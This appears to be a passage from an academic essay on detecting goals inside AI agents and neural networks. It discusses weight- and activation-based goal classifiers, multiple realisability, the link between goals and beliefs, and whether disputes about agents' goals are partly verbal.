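An agent's goal can depend on things outside the agent. A mouse may search for cheese while being aware only of searching for something yellow, and an astronaut on her way to the Evening Star is going to Venus whether she knows it or not. Chalmers responds to this kind of problem by describing the part of an attitude that depends only on the system's internal states. That part is often more useful for prediction. If we describe the mouse as searching for something yellow, we can predict that it may also run to a lemon. Similarly,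 the maze agent that learned to reach a yellow line usually went to a yellow gem.

The second argument is multiple realisability, the idea that many different mechanisms can serve the same goal. For example, each of the three corridor robots reaches the charger in its training corridor in a different way. If trained networks vary as much, a classifier trained to detect a goal from the internals of some networks may fail on others.

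To demonstrate this, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks on one of two tasks. Each task was to sort points by which of two bell-shaped distributions they came from. A straight boundary could separate the two distributions, and their means and spreads differed between tasks. Rajcic and Søgaard then tested whether linear and nonlinear classifiers could identify each network's task from its raw weights. The classifiers did no better than chance, even with 1,000 networks.

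They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly. But a network's weights completely determine how it sorts points, so they must contain information about its task. Anyone who ran a network on points from both tasks could probably tell which task it had learned. A much smaller network shows how a classifier could miss this information. The small network multiplies its input by one weight and the result by another. Its output should have the same sign as the input in task A and the opposite sign in task B.

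| First weight | Second weight | Product | Task learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | A |
| −2 | −3 | 6 | A |
| 2 | −3 | −6 | B |
| −2 | 3 | −6 | B |

Neither weight alone identifies the task, and no linear classifier can separate the two tasks using both weights, but the product of the weights does. Networks with more hidden units have many more sets of weights that perform the same task, and even a nonlinear classifier might not learn the pattern from 1,000 examples.

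The experiment also uses only raw weights, whereas most of the evidence about goals inside networks comes from activations and interventions. And a network that sorts points does not act to bring about an outcome, so its task is a goal only in a loose sense. The result is a reason not to expect one simple classifier to identify goals from the weights of any network, but it gives little evidence about what researchers can learn by studying a single network closely.

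Researchers can also measure how much mechanisms vary across training runs. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main structures in several Sokoban networks they trained separately. When Bush retrained Craftax agents from a shared starting point, many of the same weights changed each time.

Rajcic and Søgaard prefer to put AI agents in realistic simulations with other agents and watch how goal-directed behaviour emerges, rather than try to identify goals inside them. They acknowledge that people may later use the agents in ways the simulations did not cover. An account of an agent's internals is supposed to help in those cases.

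### Training a classifier on goal-directedness

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to build a classifier that detects whether a system is goal-directed at all, without identifying its goal. They count a policy as goal-directed if it looks like one that is good at earning some reward. To measure this, they generate equal numbers of random policies and policies that are near-optimal for randomly chosen rewards. A classifier then estimates the probability *q* that a given policy belongs to the near-optimal group, and the policy's score is

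*G* = *q* / (1 − *q*)

If *q* is 0.8, the score is 4, so the policy is four times as likely to arise from pursuing a random reward as from choosing actions at random. A stricter version compares policies trained on sparse rewards, which only a few states provide, with policies trained on dense rewards, which every state provides. An agent trained on sparse rewards should have to look further ahead.

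In environments with ten states, simple features separated near-optimal policies from random ones. For example, the near-optimal policies were less likely to stay in one state forever. The same features were not good enough to separate sparse from dense rewards. More powerful classifiers did this in a taxi-driving game, but their ratings hardly changed when Xu and Rivera altered 70 to 80 of a trained taxi policy's actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops. Xu and Rivera take this as evidence against their classifiers, although they also question whether the test used a good definition of coherent behaviour.

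They then applied the idea to Meta's language model LLaMA-2-7B. They trained one copy on mathematics problems in the usual way, with feedback on every token, and another with feedback on one random token per text. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the two from their activations. When they tested it on copies trained on a different set of problems, it rated the one-token copies as the most sparsely trained, followed by copies with feedback on ten tokens, then those with feedback on all tokens.

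Rajcic and Søgaard object to treating sparse training as a sign of goal-directedness. A classifier based on this assumption learns from examples that researchers have labelled as goal-directed, and without exact criteria for the label, nobody can properly check whether the classifier generalises. Xu and Rivera recognise the problem, noting that assuming certain training methods produce goal-directed systems would presuppose what they want to test.

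The labels are especially doubtful for the language model. Because the single token is chosen at random, feedback on it is on average the same as feedback on all tokens. Both copies therefore learn to predict the same text, but one gets less information at each step. That copy doesn't have to work towards a distant outcome, as an agent given a sparse reward in a game does. The classifier may be detecting how much feedback a model received. Researchers could test this by training a model with feedback on every token for fewer steps and seeing whether the classifier labels it as sparsely trained.

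### Can a goal be separated from beliefs?

Researchers often test for an internal goal by trying to change it without changing the agent's beliefs. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, question whether goals and beliefs are separate. Standard reinforcement learning starts with a description of the possible situations, then adds a reward function that rates them. Amir and colleagues propose that the description depends on the goal. For example, someone crossing a road needs to represent the pedestrian signal, while someone hailing a taxi needs to represent which taxis are free.

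In their theory, a goal is a set of preferences over the probabilities of different experiences, where an experience is a sequence of actions and observations. Experiences that are equally good for the goal belong to the same "telic state". If you only want to walk to the park, all routes there can count as one state. If you also want coffee on the way, you have to separate the routes that pass the café from those that don't.

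A new goal may therefore require distinctions that an agent has never made. For example, no edit could make the reflex robot stop in cell 3 without also changing how it represents the corridor.

In this theory, goals and beliefs are still partly separable. For simplicity, Amir and colleagues assume that the agent has a fixed model of its environment, whatever its goal. The walker who decides to get coffee groups the routes differently but still expects the same streets to lead to the same places. Amir and colleagues also draw their examples mostly from people and animals, whose representations may be more selective than those of a language model trained on text about almost everything. GPT-OSS-20B, for instance, encodes walls across the whole grid.

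Changing the grid agent's instruction but not its grid would show how separate the agent's goal and beliefs are in that network. If walls became easier or harder to decode depending on whether they blocked the new route, the goal would be affecting what the model represents.

### Storing a goal and keeping it stable

The 2026 paper *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* places goal-directedness on a continuum from simple physical systems to organisms and AI. It proposes using interventions to distinguish systems that merely appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store and stabilise information about goals.

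A variation on the target robot shows how storing and stabilising differ. Suppose the robot has no camera but keeps three copies of the number 8, and at each step it resets any copy that differs from the other two. If we change one copy to 3, the robot restores it and still goes to cell 8. If we change two copies to 3, the robot resets the remaining 8 to 3 and goes to cell 3 from then on. The first edit shows that the robot protects its destination against small changes, and the second shows that the copies store that destination.

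The value robot would fail this test, since it has no way to restore an altered entry in its table. An interpretationist could still say that it has the goal of being in cell 8, because it reliably goes there. The test can show whether a system has a certain kind of mechanism, but not whether having a goal requires one.

### Where evidence runs out

The corridor robots illustrate a dispute about definitions. The table compares the views of an interpretationist, who has seen the robots in the original corridor and the altered ones, with those of a strict representationalist, who thinks a robot has a goal only if it explicitly stores a target.

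| | Interpretationist | Strict representationalist |
|---|---|---|
| Target robot | Aims for the charger | Aims for the charger |
| Value robot | Aims for cell 8 | Has no goal |
| Reflex robot | Aims for black floor, if talk of goals helps at all | Has no goal |

The two can agree about how every robot works and what it would do in any corridor. They disagree only about whether to call the value robot's disposition a goal, and no further experiment on the robot would settle that. Chalmers expects there to be several notions close to "belief" and "desire", and regards disputes over which of them should be called by those names as at least partly verbal.

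Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, avoids such disputes by describing language models as having "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, explains that Chalmers defines these terms as interpretationists define real beliefs and desires, but only as a stipulation. People who disagree about whether a model really wants anything can still investigate what it quasi-desires.

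Other disagreements are about the networks themselves. Experiments can show whether editing a particular state redirects an agent across many situations, whether separately trained networks share a mechanism, and whether changing an agent's goal also changes what it represents. A sceptic can accept all these results and still deny that the experiments measure goal-directedness itself.

Even when everyone agrees on what "goal" means, there may be no fact about exactly which goal an agent has. This is harmless if only the scale of the agent's rewards is undetermined, but it matters if the agent has no settled preference between outcomes. Chalmers discusses language models whose answers to a question change with the prompt, and compares them to people who neither fully believe something nor fully disbelieve it. Similarly, if an agent's choice between two outcomes changes with trivial details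 of wording, and nothing inside it consistently favours either one, it may have no fixed goal of bringing about one rather than the other.
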